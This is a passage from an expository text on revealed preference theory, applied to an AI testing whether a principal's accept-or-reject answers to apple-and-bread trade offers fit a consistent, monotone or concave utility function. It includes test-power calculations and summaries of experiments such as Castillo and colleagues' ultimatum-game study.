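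If every offer brings in a new bundle, her answers cannot expose a contradiction, even if the status quo moves. We can always give the new bundle a higher number than the bundle she held if she accepts it, and a lower number if she rejects it, because it has not appeared in any earlier comparison. In the table, offer 4 was the first that could expose a contradiction, because it brought back (3, 2).

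Purchases have a similar problem when budgets do not cross. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) gives an example with two budgets, the larger of which contains everything in the smaller. A shopper cannot violate GARP whatever she buys from them. Her choices from two budgets can conflict only if each budget contains bundles that the other does not. Similarly, her answers to a series of trade offers can conflict only if the offers return to bundles she has already compared.

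### Arrows and cycles

To see when answers conflict, draw each bundle as a point. For each answer, draw an arrow from the bundle she passed up to the bundle she chose. An accepted trade gives an arrow from the status quo to the offer, and a rejected one gives an arrow from the offer back to the status quo. The table gives these arrows:

- (3, 2) → (2, 3)
- (1, 4) → (2, 3)
- (2, 3) → (1, 5)
- (3, 2) → (1, 5)

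On the strict reading, a utility function fits her answers exactly when there is no cycle, meaning no path along the arrows that returns to its starting point.

As with purchases, a cycle rules out a utility function because utility has to rise along every arrow, so a bundle in the cycle would have to have higher utility than itself.

For the converse, suppose there is no cycle. If we follow the arrows from any bundle, we never revisit one, and there are only finitely many bundles, so we eventually reach one that no arrow leaves. We remove every such bundle, together with the arrows that lead to it, and repeat until no bundles are left. If this takes r rounds, we give the number r to the bundles removed in the first round, r − 1 to those removed in the second, and so on down to 1. Whenever an arrow goes from x to y, x can't be removed until after y, so y gets the higher number. Bundles that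 never appeared in an offer can have any number.

In the example, the procedure first removes (1, 5) and assigns it utility 3. It then removes (2, 3) and assigns it 2. Finally, it removes (3, 2) and (1, 4) together and assigns both 1. This tie does not show that she is indifferent between the two bundles, because her answers do not rank them. If she had accepted offer 4, the last arrow would have run from (1, 5) to (3, 2) and completed a cycle through (2, 3). Every bundle would then have had an arrow leaving it, so the procedure could not have removed any. The same procedure therefore both tests the answers and builds the utility function.

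*A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications* (Lahiri, 2002) uses this numbering to prove a more general result that allows for ties. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) states the same no-cycle condition for choices from pairs, and explains that experimenters usually settle for pairs because there are far fewer of them than possible menus. Ten options can form 1,013 menus of two or more, but only 45 pairs.

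Richter's theorem covers choices from menus of any kind. It uses his congruence axiom, which says that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, and she chooses y when x is available, then she must also be willing to choose x. Wakker (1989), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference*, restates the axiom using arrows drawn from the chosen option to the others. Every arrow in a cycle must have a partner pointing the opposite way, and the pair represents a tie.

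For trade offers, this matters if the principal can also answer "I don't mind", which gives a two-way arrow. A cycle of ties is consistent, but a single strict preference in the cycle makes it a contradiction. If she can only accept or reject, and no offer is repeated, there are no two-way arrows, so congruence only requires that there are no cycles.

Samuelson's weak axiom is almost useless here, because two answers about different pairs of bundles cannot contradict each other directly. A cycle needs at least three answers unless the AI repeats an offer. Wakker gives a result, first published by Kenneth Arrow in 1959, that the weak axiom is sufficient if the AI observes her choice from every pair and every group of three. Suppose she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and the AI then lets her pick from all three. If she picks A, she passes up B, which she chose over A before. Picking B or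 C would conflict with an earlier answer in the same way.

### More is better, as extra arrows

Afriat's theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the shopper prefers more to less. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, show how to use this assumption with any menu, including one with two bundles. They start from a dominance relation, a list of comparisons that the tester takes for granted. In our case, one bundle dominates another if it has more of some good and no less of any other. We can draw these comparisons as extra arrows from each bundle to those that dominate it.

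On the strict reading, a monotone utility function fits her answers exactly when the combined arrows contain no cycle. On the weak reading, one fits unless a cycle includes a dominance arrow. Cycles made entirely of her answers are allowed because she might be indifferent among the bundles in them. Nishimura and colleagues also prove that when a finite list of answers passes, a continuous monotone function fits it. Unlike Afriat's theorem, their result does not guarantee a concave one.

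Consider a principal who starts with four apples and four loaves and accepts three trades in a row:

(4, 4) → (2, 7) → (1, 10) → (3.9, 3.9)

She gives up two apples for three loaves, then one apple for three loaves, and finally 6.1 loaves for 2.9 apples. She agreed to every trade and ends up with a tenth of an apple and a tenth of a loaf less than she started with. This is a money pump, and if she kept accepting trades like these, she would lose a whole apple and a whole loaf in ten rounds.

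Her answers alone do not form a cycle. The arrows run in a straight line, and a function that gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the bundles in order fits them even on the strict reading. That function says that she likes (3.9, 3.9) better than (4, 4), which is odd but not contradictory. The contradiction appears when we assume that she prefers more to less, which adds an arrow from (3.9, 3.9) back to (4, 4). A monotone function would have to satisfy

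U(3.9, 3.9) ≥ U(1, 10) ≥ U(2, 7) ≥ U(4, 4) > U(3.9, 3.9),

which is impossible.

The inequalities here use the weak reading, which already allows for indifference, so indifference cannot explain her answers. If the last offer had been (4, 4), she would have ended where she started and might have been indifferent among the three bundles. The missing tenths serve the same purpose as the one-cent fee. They also mean that the AI doesn't have to bring back exactly the same bundle, which may rarely come up twice in ordinary trading.

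### Real trades limit what the AI can ask

The AI can use a real trade to test her preference between two bundles only if she holds one of them. Suppose she starts with A and prefers it to B, C and D, but also prefers B to C, C to D, and D to B. She will reject every offer and keep A, so the AI will never be able to offer her the trades that would reveal the cycle.

With only three bundles, this does no harm. If she refuses to give up A for either B or C, she ranks A above both, so no cycle can include it. B and C alone cannot form a cycle unless the AI repeats a question. But with four or more bundles, if the principal prefers what she already has, any amount of inconsistency about the rest can go undetected.

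One solution is to ask hypothetical questions, such as "If you had B, would you take C for it?" Another is to ask many questions and carry out only one, picked at random afterwards, as Castillo and colleagues did in their experiment. She then has a reason to answer every question honestly, and the AI can name any status quo, provided it can give her that bundle if the question is picked. People may also answer differently about things they already own, so her choice between B and C may depend on which she starts with.

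### The chance of catching a coin-flipper

Passing a test is weaker evidence of consistency if someone could easily have passed by accident. The power of a test is the probability that it detects inconsistency in answers given by a specified alternative rule. The simplest such rule is to accept or reject each offer by flipping a coin.

Suppose the AI offers every pair among m bundles once. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(m(m−1)/2) patterns of answers, all equally likely for a coin-flipper. Mathematicians call such a pattern a tournament, as if every bundle had played every other, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives the same count. If a pattern has no cycle, it ranks all the bundles from best to worst, and each ranking corresponds to exactly one pattern. There are m! rankings, so the probability that a coin-flipper passes is

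m! / 2^(m(m−1)/2).

| Bundles | Questions | Possible patterns | Patterns without a cycle | Coin-flipper passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 5,040 | 0.24% |

A pass is therefore almost no evidence of consistency when the test uses only three bundles, but with six it is good evidence that she was not answering at random.

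Allowing for mistakes quickly reduces a test's power. With four bundles, we can make any pattern consistent by reversing at most one answer, so a test that allowed one mistake would pass everyone who answered at random. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which tests whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time, calculates this effect for its own tests. In one of them, a random chooser has a 9% chance of passing with no errors allowed, 26% with one and 41% with two. In its most demanding test, which combines many decisions, the chance stays below one in 100,000 even with two errors allowed.

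### Bronars' method

For purchases there is usually no simple formula like the one for pairs, so researchers simulate random shoppers. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Gary Becker, who in 1962 considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned it into a measure of power. For each budget in the real test, a computer picks a random bundle that uses up all the money. It then checks the resulting list for GARP violations and repeats the process many times. The power is the share of simulated shoppers who violate GARP. R Documentation's *bronars* describes a free program that does this with 1,000 simulated shoppers by default.

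For trade offers, the equivalent is to simulate principals who answer each offer by flipping a coin. If the AI asks about every pair, it can use the formula above instead, but simulation also works for an irregular list of offers or one with extra dominance arrows.

Andreoni and colleagues apply Bronars' method to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and a partner. In the other, people chose gambles by trading off the size of a prize against the chance of winning it. Bronars proposed three versions of random choice, and the table shows how often each violates GARP.

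| Who chooses | Dividing money | Choosing gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Random bundle on the budget line | 75% | 91% |
| Random budget shares, equal on average | 59% | 80% |
| Random budget shares, centred on real ones | 44% | 86% |
| Real participants | 9% | 44% |

Real participants were more consistent than any of the random shoppers, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which version of the random shopper is used. Such dependence is common. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), an experiment on market choices, simulated random choices passed GARP between 23% and 68% of the time, depending on how the computer generated them. A figure for power therefore means little unless it is reported with the rule used to generate the random choices.

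### Harder cases than coin flips

Few people answer at random, so a test that detects random answers may still miss more realistic kinds of inconsistency. Andreoni and colleagues make this objection to Bronars' method. If the budgets cross only where nobody wants to buy, random choices will often violate GARP, but real people will pass whether or not they maximize utility.

One suggestion is to draw each simulated shopper's choices from those that real participants made on the same budgets. In one example, two people choose from two budgets without violating GARP. If we mix their choices at random, a quarter of the simulated shoppers violate it. In another example with the same budgets, none do. Bronars' method gives a violation rate of about 12% in both examples because it ignores what people chose.

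For trade offers, the equivalent mistake is to use bundles with an obvious order. If the AI asks about every pair among (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (6, 6), someone who answers by flipping a coin still passes only 2.2% of the time. But nearly everyone wants more food, so nearly everyone will pass, including people who would contradict themselves if they had to give up apples for bread. Bundles like (4, 4), (2, 7) and (1, 10) are better because none has more of both foods than another, and she might plausibly choose any of them.

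A person can also have no stable ranking and still rarely produce cycles. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, study someone who forms a fresh, random impression of each option's value every time she compares two options, then picks the one that seems worth more. Suppose option A always seems worth 2. Option B seems worth 4 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, and option C seems worth 3 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise. If she makes all three comparisons, she produces a cycle with probability 8/27, or about 30%. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no other choice of values makes a cycle more likely.

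Rubinstein and Segal also consider someone who has several complete rankings in mind and picks one at random for each comparison. Her choices among three options form a cycle with probability at most one third. Both kinds of people therefore look consistent on three bundles at least two thirds of the time, and a tester who saw only a few cycles could easily mistake them for people with stable preferences who occasionally slip. More bundles help here too. Rubinstein and Segal show that if someone's fresh impressions of every option are equally likely to be high or low, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

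The order of the questions can also affect whether a cycle appears. Suppose she remembers her latest impression of an option from one comparison to the next, but forgets it after that. If each option has two possible values and someone else picks the best order for avoiding cycles, the chance of a cycle is at most 1/16. If that person can also see her first impressions before deciding what to ask next, they can avoid cycles altogether. An AI that chooses its own order could make her look more consistent than she is, perhaps unintentionally. Randomizing the order reduces this risk.

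### What consistency costs in questions

The same number of questions can give a very strong test or no test at all. Here are four ways to use 15.

| Design | Bundles | Coin-flipper passes |
|---|---|---|
| One status quo, 15 different offers | 16 | 100% |
| One large loop, each bundle against the next | 15 | 99.99% |
| Five separate groups of three, every pair in each | 15 | 23.7% |
| Every pair among six bundles | 6 | 2.2% |

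A single loop of 15 comparisons is a weak test because someone answering at random fails only if all 15 arrows point the same way around the loop. Separate groups of three bundles are better, since random answers have a 25% chance of forming a cycle in each group. Asking about every pair among six bundles is better still, because each answer belongs to many possible cycles.

Asking about every pair also makes failures easy to explain, because any cycle then implies a cycle of just three bundles. A longer cycle contains two bundles that are not next to each other. She has compared those too, and whichever way that arrow points, it completes a smaller cycle. We can repeat this until only three bundles remain. The AI can then show her three answers that conflict and ask which one she wants to change. With purchases, the shortest cycle can be very long.

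However, the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of bundles. Ten bundles need 45 questions, and 20 need 190. Few people would answer that many questions about apples and bread carefully. Six or seven bundles are enough to catch nearly all coin-flippers, so an AI that wants to learn about more bundles can test consistency on a small group and ask fewer questions about the others.

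An AI that tries to ask fewer questions may accidentally skip the ones that could expose a contradiction. If she prefers B to A and C to B, an efficient program will infer that she prefers C to A and not ask. A good sorting method can use such inferences to rank six bundles in at most ten questions, instead of asking about all 15 pairs. But a cycle can appear only if the AI asks a question whose answer it could have inferred and she gives the opposite answer. A program that never asks such questions will always produce a consistent ranking, even if she answers at random.

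## Testing whether more is better and whether mixtures are liked

If every offer would swap the same status quo for a new bundle, some utility function fits any answers the principal gives. Such offers can still test whether a utility function with the usual properties fits, namely one that is monotone (more is better) and concave (mixtures are good). d'Aspremont (2003) gives the standard reasons for assuming these properties: consumers have an appetite for goods, each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, and people like variety.

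If she fails such a test, at least one of the assumptions about her tastes is wrong. Her preferences can still be consistent, because some other utility function fits her answers.

### More is better

Suppose she holds (4, 4), accepts (2, 7) and rejects (3, 8). A monotone function would have to satisfy

U(3, 8) > U(2, 7) ≥ U(4, 4) ≥ U(3, 8),

which is impossible. She was willing to move to two apples and seven loaves, but not to the same bundle with an extra apple and an extra loaf.

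Say that one bundle contains more than another when it dominates it, as (3, 8) dominates (2, 7). With a single status quo, a monotone function fits her answers unless she does one of the following:

- rejects a bundle that contains more than one she accepted;
- rejects a bundle that contains more than the status quo;
- accepts a bundle when the status quo contains more.

These three patterns are the only possible failures. If we draw her answers as arrows, each arrow starts or ends at the status quo. Any cycle that includes a dominance arrow must therefore pass through the status quo and contain one of the three patterns.

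The test has no power unless some bundles contain more than others. From (4, 4), the AI could offer (1, 10), (2, 7), (3, 5), (6, 3) and (9, 2). More apples always means fewer loaves here, so all 32 patterns of answers pass. Now suppose the AI asks for two apples each time and offers one loaf in return, then two, and so on up to ten. If her utility function is monotone, she rejects the offers up to some number of loaves and accepts the rest, so only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns pass. Someone who flips a coin for each answer passes about 1% of the time.

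Nearly all real people will pass this test, as they will with any offers in an obvious order. The principal's answers are still useful because they show roughly how many loaves she wants for two apples.

### Liking mixtures

Suppose instead that she holds (4, 4) and accepts both (1, 6) and (6, 1). She passes the monotone test, since she rejected nothing and (4, 4) does not contain more than either bundle. But the half-and-half mixture of the two is (3.5, 3.5). If her utility function is concave, then

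U(3.5, 3.5) ≥ ½U(1, 6) + ½U(6, 1) ≥ U(4, 4).

If it is also monotone, U(4, 4) must be greater than U(3.5, 3.5), so no function can be both.

Her answers are reasonable, since she may want to bake an apple cake or make sandwiches for a party, and four of each is too few for either. The function a² + b² fits her answers because it gives 32 to (4, 4) and 37 to each of the others.

A rejection can also conflict with concavity. Suppose she accepts (0, 10) and rejects (2, 8). None of the bundles (0, 10), (2, 8) and (4, 4) has at least as much of both goods as another, so she passes the monotone test. But (2, 7) is halfway between (4, 4) and (0, 10), so a concave function must give it at least as high a value as (4, 4). Since (2, 8) has one more loaf than (2, 7), she should have accepted it.

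In general, a monotone concave function fits her answers if and only if no mixture of the status quo and the bundles she accepted contains less than the status quo or a bundle she rejected. The status quo and each accepted bundle count as mixtures themselves.

We have just seen why the condition is necessary. To see that it is sufficient, take the status quo or any rejected bundle and call it k. Because k does not contain more than any of the mixtures, we can find positive prices at which none of them costs less than k. Then define

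U(x) = the smallest value of (cost of x − cost of k) over all such k, each at its own prices.

This function is at least 0 at every bundle she accepted, 0 at the status quo, and at most 0 at every bundle she rejected, so it rationalizes her answers. Like the function in Afriat's theorem, it is the minimum of increasing linear functions, so it is monotone and concave.

Purchases differ from answers to trade offers because each purchase comes with prices. If a shopper buys (4, 4) when apples and loaves cost 1 each, every bundle she likes better must cost more than 8, so her budget line separates (4, 4) from those bundles. A concave function needs a line like this at every bundle. Each purchase supplies one, so concavity adds nothing testable to GARP.

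A trade offer doesn't come with such a line, and sometimes none exists. Let an apple cost p and a loaf cost q. If she holds (4, 4) and accepts (1, 6), then (1, 6) must cost at least as much as (4, 4). So p + 6q ≥ 4p + 4q, and an apple is worth at most two thirds of a loaf. If she also accepts (6, 1), the same calculation shows that a loaf is worth at most two thirds of an apple. No positive prices satisfy both conditions.

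*Revealed preference analysis for convex rationalizations on nonlinear budget sets* (Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, 2012) shows that purchases too can test whether she likes mixtures if the budgets are nonlinear. A trade offer is an extreme case of a nonlinear budget, since it consists of just two bundles.

The test can show whether she likes mixtures, but it does not measure how quickly her utility levels off. Kalandrakis (2010) proves in *Rationalizable voting* that no finite list of yes-or-no answers can distinguish concave functions from quasiconcave ones, which only have to rank a mixture at least as high as the worse of its ingredients.

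Whether they reveal it depends on the offers. The five bundles (1, 10), (2, 7), (3, 5), (6, 3) and (9, 2) can't reveal it, just as they couldn't test monotonicity. Together with (4, 4), they lie on a curve that bends like an ordinary indifference curve, so no mixture of these bundles has less of both goods than another bundle on the curve. All 32 patterns of answers fit a monotone concave function. To test for concavity, the AI has to offer bundles on either side of the status quo whose mixture is slightly worse than it, like (1, 6) and (6, 1), or a bundle slightly better than a mixture of others, like (2, 8).

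### A linear program without prices

When the status quo changes between offers, we can test for a monotone concave function with a linear program similar to the one for purchases. For each bundle x_i in the record, the program searches for a utility number u_i and a list of positive slopes g_i, one slope for each good. A slope is the utility that a little more of that good would add. The numbers must satisfy two sets of inequalities:

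- u_j ≤ u_i + g_i · (x_j − x_i) for every pair of bundles i and j;
- u_i ≥ u_j whenever she chose bundle i over bundle j.

The product g_i · (x_j − x_i) is the sum of the changes in each good, each multiplied by its slope. The first set of inequalities therefore requires that no bundle's utility lies above the flat surface that touches the utility function at x_i. In Afriat's inequalities, the slopes are the observed prices times a single unknown number λ_i. Here there are no observed prices, so every slope is unknown.

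With two goods and 20 different offers from one status quo, there are 21 bundles and 63 unknowns. The program has 420 inequalities of the first kind and 20 of the second, which is a small problem for a computer. If the program has a solution, then the function that assigns each bundle x the smallest value of u_i + g_i · (x − x_i) over all bundles i is a utility function that fits her answers.

The failed example shows how the program detects a contradiction. Let g be the slope for apples at (4, 4) and h the slope for loaves. If she accepts (1, 6), the inequalities require 2h ≥ 3g. If she accepts (6, 1), they require 2g ≥ 3h. Adding these gives 2g + 2h ≥ 3g + 3h, which is false when both slopes are positive.

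The program can also predict answers. Vandenberghe and Zymnis (2005) provide code for an example in Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*. They rank 40 random bundles of two goods by a known utility function, a weighted sum of square roots. The program receives the ranking but not the function, and must compare each of the 40 bundles with a new one, (0.5, 0.5).

For each bundle, the code solves the program twice, once to make the bundle's utility as high as possible relative to the new one and once to make it as low as possible. If the bundle is no worse both times, it is at least as good as the new one under every function that fits the ranking. The program places 14 bundles above the new one and 21 below it, and leaves five undecided. An AI could use the undecided cases to choose its next questions. But the ranking contains all 780 pairwise comparisons, far more than a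 person would answer, so an AI with a shorter record should expect more undecided cases.

These slopes can be zero, which is fine when the ranking is known to be sound. A test on the weak reading has to exclude zero slopes, because otherwise the constant function would fit every record. We can exclude them by requiring every slope to be at least 1, as with the multipliers for purchases.

### An experiment with 117 yes-or-no answers

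The tester can also choose a different meaning of "more". Nishimura and colleagues' test works with any dominance relation the tester is willing to assume. For example, they suggest that one gamble dominates another if, for every prize level, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more.

Castillo and colleagues needed a different relation for the ultimatum game, where a bundle is a payment to the proposer and a payment to the responder. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, so if the responder's utility rose with both payments, she would accept every offer that gave each of them something. But people often reject unfair divisions. In an average game, about half the participants rejected the smallest amount a proposer could offer, and all of them would fail a test that assumed plain monotonicity.

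Castillo and colleagues therefore assume a weaker condition, quasi-monotonicity, which requires a responder to like any change in which neither player loses and she gains at least as much as the proposer. Suppose she accepts $10 for herself and $40 for the proposer. She must also accept $15 and $43, because she gains $5 and the proposer gains $3. She may still reject $15 and $60, because the proposer gains $20. She must always accept a division that gives her at least as much as the proposer, because rejecting it leaves both with nothing.

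The experiment took place at Georgetown University, and the analysis covers 83 students. Each played nine games, as both proposer and responder. In three games, the players divided a fixed sum of $36, $48 or $60. In the other six, each dollar for the responder cost the proposer from 20 cents to $5. Responders accepted or rejected each of the 13 possible divisions in a game before learning which one the proposer had chosen, which gave 117 answers per person. The experimenters paid each pair for one randomly chosen game. There were no further rounds, so a rejection could not serve as a bargaining move.

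Of the 83 responders, 54 (65%) never violated quasi-monotonicity, and 90% had at most five violations. Castillo and colleagues compared them with simulated responders who followed several random rules.

| Who answers | Average violations of quasi-monotonicity | Average violations with convexity added |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 47.1 | 58.6 |
| Random minimum demand in each game | 34.2 | 62.6 |
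| Accepts each offer as often as real people did | 7.1 | 16.3 |
| Minimum demands drawn from real ones | 8.2 | 24.0 |
| Real participants | 2.4 | 16.1 |

Nearly all the simulated responders had at least one violation, so a perfect record is good evidence against all four random rules. But comparing the real participants with coin-flippers, who averaged 47 violations, exaggerates how orderly the participants were. The simulations based on real acceptance rates and real demands are a fairer comparison, and they averaged seven or eight violations, compared with 2.4 for real people.

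A more serious problem is that 31 of the 54 people with perfect records accepted every offer. Of the 52 people who rejected something, only 23 (44%) had perfect records. Accepting everything is sensible for someone who only wants money, but a person who ticked "accept" without reading would have given the same answers. The two can't be told apart in this experiment because a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, so no offer can leave them worse off. An AI whose principal holds (4, 4) can include an offer such as (3, 3), which an attentive principal should reject.

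The last column of the table adds the assumption that responders like mixtures, which economists call convexity of preferences. Neither player gets anything in the status quo, so mixing it with an accepted offer gives a smaller version of the same offer. A responder who accepts $1 for herself and $2 for the proposer must therefore accept 10 cents for herself and 20 cents for the proposer.

Only the 31 people who accepted everything met this condition. Another 45 of the 83 participants (54%) had at least six violations. On average, the real participants did no better than simulated people who accepted each offer at random, at the same rates as the real participants. Within a single game, however, all but five participants had a clear minimum, rejecting everything below it and accepting everything above it. The violations of convexity came from comparing one game with another.

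A reasonable dislike of unfairness can produce this pattern. Castillo and colleagues give the example of a responder whose utility is her payment in dollars minus the distance between her share of the total and one half. If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. If she is offered $1 and the proposer would get $2, her share is a third, so her utility from accepting is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83, and she accepts. If she is offered 10 cents and the proposer would get 20 cents, her share is the same, but her utility from accepting is 0.1 − 1/6, or about −0.07, so she rejects. She maximizes a utility function but still fails the convexity test.

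The same people also acted as proposers and chose from budget lines, so Castillo and colleagues could test those choices with GARP. Sixty-nine of the 83 passed, and nine more failed by a negligible amount, while 90% of simulated random proposers failed. Of the 69 who passed, 70% also had perfect records as responders, compared with 43% of the other 14. This suggests that people who choose consistently from budget lines are also more likely to give consistent yes-or-no answers, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

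Castillo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 people at Texas A&M University. This time 45% had no violations of quasi-monotonicity and 78% had at most five. Only 20% satisfied convexity as well.

### When more is not better

The principal may have limited room for bread. Suppose she holds (4, 4) and accepts (1, 6) and (6, 1) because she can carry only seven items home. Her answers fit the function −(a + b − 7)², which is concave and highest at seven items. It gives 0 to both accepted bundles and −1 to (4, 4). Her answers are therefore consistent with concavity alone, but not with monotonicity and concavity together.

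Kalandrakis shows how to test for concavity without assuming that more is better. His subject is legislators, who usually have a favourite policy and dislike moving away from it in any direction, but a vote between two proposals has the same form as a trade offer. On the strict reading, the test goes as follows:

1. Find a bundle that she passed up, never chose, and that is not a mixture of other bundles in the record.
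2. Delete it, along with every comparison in which she passed it up.
3. Repeat. If this removes every comparison, a concave function fits her answers. If it gets stuck first, none does.

The test works because a concave function is at least as high at a mixture as at the mixture's worst ingredient. So any group of bundles has a worst one that is not a mixture of the others.

For the principal who accepted (1, 6) and (6, 1), step 1 finds (4, 4), and deleting it removes both comparisons, so she passes. Suppose she also accepts (8, 8). Then (4, 4) lies inside the triangle formed by her three accepted bundles, so it is a mixture of them. It is also the only bundle she passed up, so the procedure cannot continue. No concave function fits her answers, whether or not she likes having more.

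The test requires the AI to know how much of each good a bundle contains. This is easy for apples and harder for paintings or holidays, where someone has to decide which qualities to measure. Kalandrakis proves that if the analyst can place the options anywhere on a scale, concave functions can fit every set of votes, whatever favourite point each voter is assigned. With two or more scales, this remains true even when options come up repeatedly, as long as no voter's choices form a cycle. An AI that worked out the qualities of each option from the principal's answers could therefore fit a concave function to any answers that don't form a cycle.

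If she has a favourite bundle, her answers can also help to locate it. Suppose she holds (4, 4), accepts (8, 4) and rejects (6, 6). She fails the monotone test, since (6, 6) contains more of both goods than (4, 4). If her utility function is concave, her favourite cannot be (6, 10). The bundle (6, 6) lies inside the triangle formed by (4, 4), (8, 4) and (6, 10), so a concave function must rank it at least as high as the worst of the three. But she chose (4, 4) over (6, 6) and (8, 4) over (4, 4), so if (6, 10) were her favourite, all three corners would be better than (6, 6). Her favourite could still be a bundle with many apples and little bread, such as (9, 3).

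*Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2026) extends Afriat's theorem to people with an unknown favourite bundle, or ideal point. The first version of the theorem adds the ideal point to Afriat's inequalities as an extra bundle with the highest utility. But without monotonicity, the constant function again satisfies these inequalities, so every dataset passes.

To get a real test, Seror adds a condition based on single-peaked preferences. A person's preferences are single-peaked if moving towards her ideal point never makes her worse off, even when she moves by a different amount on each good. On this assumption, her rejection of (6, 6) is enough to rule out every ideal point with at least six apples and six loaves, because moving from (4, 4) to (6, 6) would have brought her closer to any of them on both goods.

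This assumption is stronger than concavity, and it can fail when goods go together. Someone whose ideal is ten slices of bread and ten of cheese may not want four more slices of bread while she has only four of cheese. Seror's test checks only part of the assumption. At each observed choice, the slope of utility in each good must be zero or point towards her ideal amount of that good, and the slopes cannot all be zero unless she already has her ideal amounts.

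Seror's data come from a survey in which people gave two answers per round, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The two answers had to satisfy a linear constraint, like a shopper's budget, so people could not always give the answers they wanted. Suppose the answers must add up to 10 and a respondent chooses (6, 4). Her ideal cannot have a higher first answer and a lower second one, because she could have moved towards it by choosing (7, 3). It also cannot have a lower first answer and a higher second one, because she could have chosen (5, 5). Her ideal answers must therefore be either both at least as high as the ones she chose or both no higher.

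A constraint that slopes the other way narrows down where her ideal can be. Suppose the first answer must exceed the second by 5, and she chooses (7, 2). By the same reasoning, her ideal has either a first answer of at most 7 and a second of at least 2, or a first answer of at least 7 and a second of at most 2. Combined with the earlier round, this means that either her ideal first answer is between 6 and 7 and her second is at least 4, or her first is at most 6 and her second is between 2 and 4. Once the tester picks a candidate ideal point, the remaining step is to search for cycles, as in GARP, with each constraint reoriented toward that point.

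In June 2024, shortly after the European Parliament election, 469 people in France took the survey. They rated how far they agreed with two statements, that policies should support disadvantaged groups and that policies should support groups that contribute to the economy. They answered freely, then completed 19 constrained rounds. Seror measured consistency as the largest share of the constrained rounds that could fit a single ideal point. The average was 0.82, or between 15 and 16 of the 19 rounds. For the median respondent, the possible ideal points covered less than 1% of the answer space.

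Random answers to the same rounds always failed the exact test. But Seror did not pay people according to their answers, and he points out that low consistency could come from lack of effort or confusion about the sliders as well as from preferences without a single peak.

He and Hu (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability*, studied how much computing the test needs. Each constraint can face one of two ways, so 19 rounds give 524,288 combinations. He and Hu prove that with two questions, at most 114 of them matter, and give a fast method for finding them. Measuring partial consistency by finding the largest set of rounds that fit one ideal point is NP-hard, so no method can be fast for every large survey unless P = NP. Still, a standard solver took less than a second per person for Seror's 19 rounds.

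## Testing for fixed exchange rates and for expected utility

Besides assuming that the principal likes having more and likes mixtures, a tester can assume that an apple is always worth the same amount to her, and so is a loaf, however many she holds. Her utility function is then pa + qb for some positive numbers p and q, and whether a trade is good or bad for her doesn't depend on the status quo. This assumption is reasonable if she plans to resell the goods at market prices, and roughly right for trades that are small compared with what she owns.

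On this assumption, the tester can record just the exchange, such as (−2, +3) for two apples given up and three loaves received. Each trade is a point on a graph, with the change in apples on the horizontal axis and the change in loaves on the vertical axis. Trades worth exactly nothing to her lie on the line pa + qb = 0, which slopes down through the origin. Accepted trades must lie on or above this line, and rejected trades on or below it. With three goods, the line becomes a plane.

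The assumption makes offers from a single status quo a strong test. Suppose the AI offers someone loaves for her apples at 15 different rates. She should accept the offers that give more loaves per apple than an apple is worth to her and reject the rest, so only 16 of the 32,768 possible patterns of answers pass. Someone who answers by flipping coins passes 0.05% of the time, compared with 100% when any utility function is allowed. The offers have to reuse the same goods. If each one swapped an apple for something that appeared in no other offer, we could fit any answers by valuing each new good above or below an apple.

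### A principal with no fixed rates

Suppose she holds (4, 4), and the AI asks about two trades before carrying out either. She accepts (−2, +3) and rejects (−3, +6).

If rates are fixed, accepting means that 3q ≥ 2p, so an apple is worth at most 1.5 loaves. Rejecting means that 6q ≤ 3p, so an apple is worth at least 2 loaves. No fixed rates satisfy both.

Her answers are still sensible, because the function a^0.4 b^0.6 rationalizes both. It gives 4 to the status quo, about 4.24 to (2, 7) and about 3.98 to (1, 10). Under this function she needs about 2.35 loaves to make up for losing two apples, and another 3.73 for losing a third. The function is also monotone and concave, so she passes the test for liking mixtures.

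A short calculation, called a certificate, proves the failure, and anyone can check it without searching through possible rates. It combines the accepted trade, taken seven times, with the reverse of the rejected trade, taken four times.

| | Apples | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Seven accepted trades | −14 | +21 |
| Four reversals of the rejected trade | +12 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −3 |

Together, these 11 trades leave her with two fewer apples and three fewer loaves, so they make her worse off. This could not happen at fixed rates, because none of the trades would make her worse off on its own. A shorter certificate uses the accepted trade twice and the reversal once, which leaves her with one fewer apple and the same amount of bread.

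Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that every failure has a certificate like this. Applied to trades between any number of goods, it implies that exactly one of the following is true:

- there are positive values for the goods at which every accepted trade is worth at least zero and every rejected trade at most zero;
- some combination of accepted trades and reversed rejected trades, with repeats allowed, loses some of at least one good and gains none of any.

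Both cannot be true, because trades that are each worth at least zero cannot add up to a trade worth less than zero. By the lemma, one of them must be true. With two goods we can see why. Each answer that exchanges one good for the other sets an upper or a lower limit on p/q, and if no ratio fits, some lower limit is above some upper limit. Combining the two trades that set those limits gives the certificate. For any number of goods, a linear program finds either the values or the certificate.

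### When a rejection can be reversed

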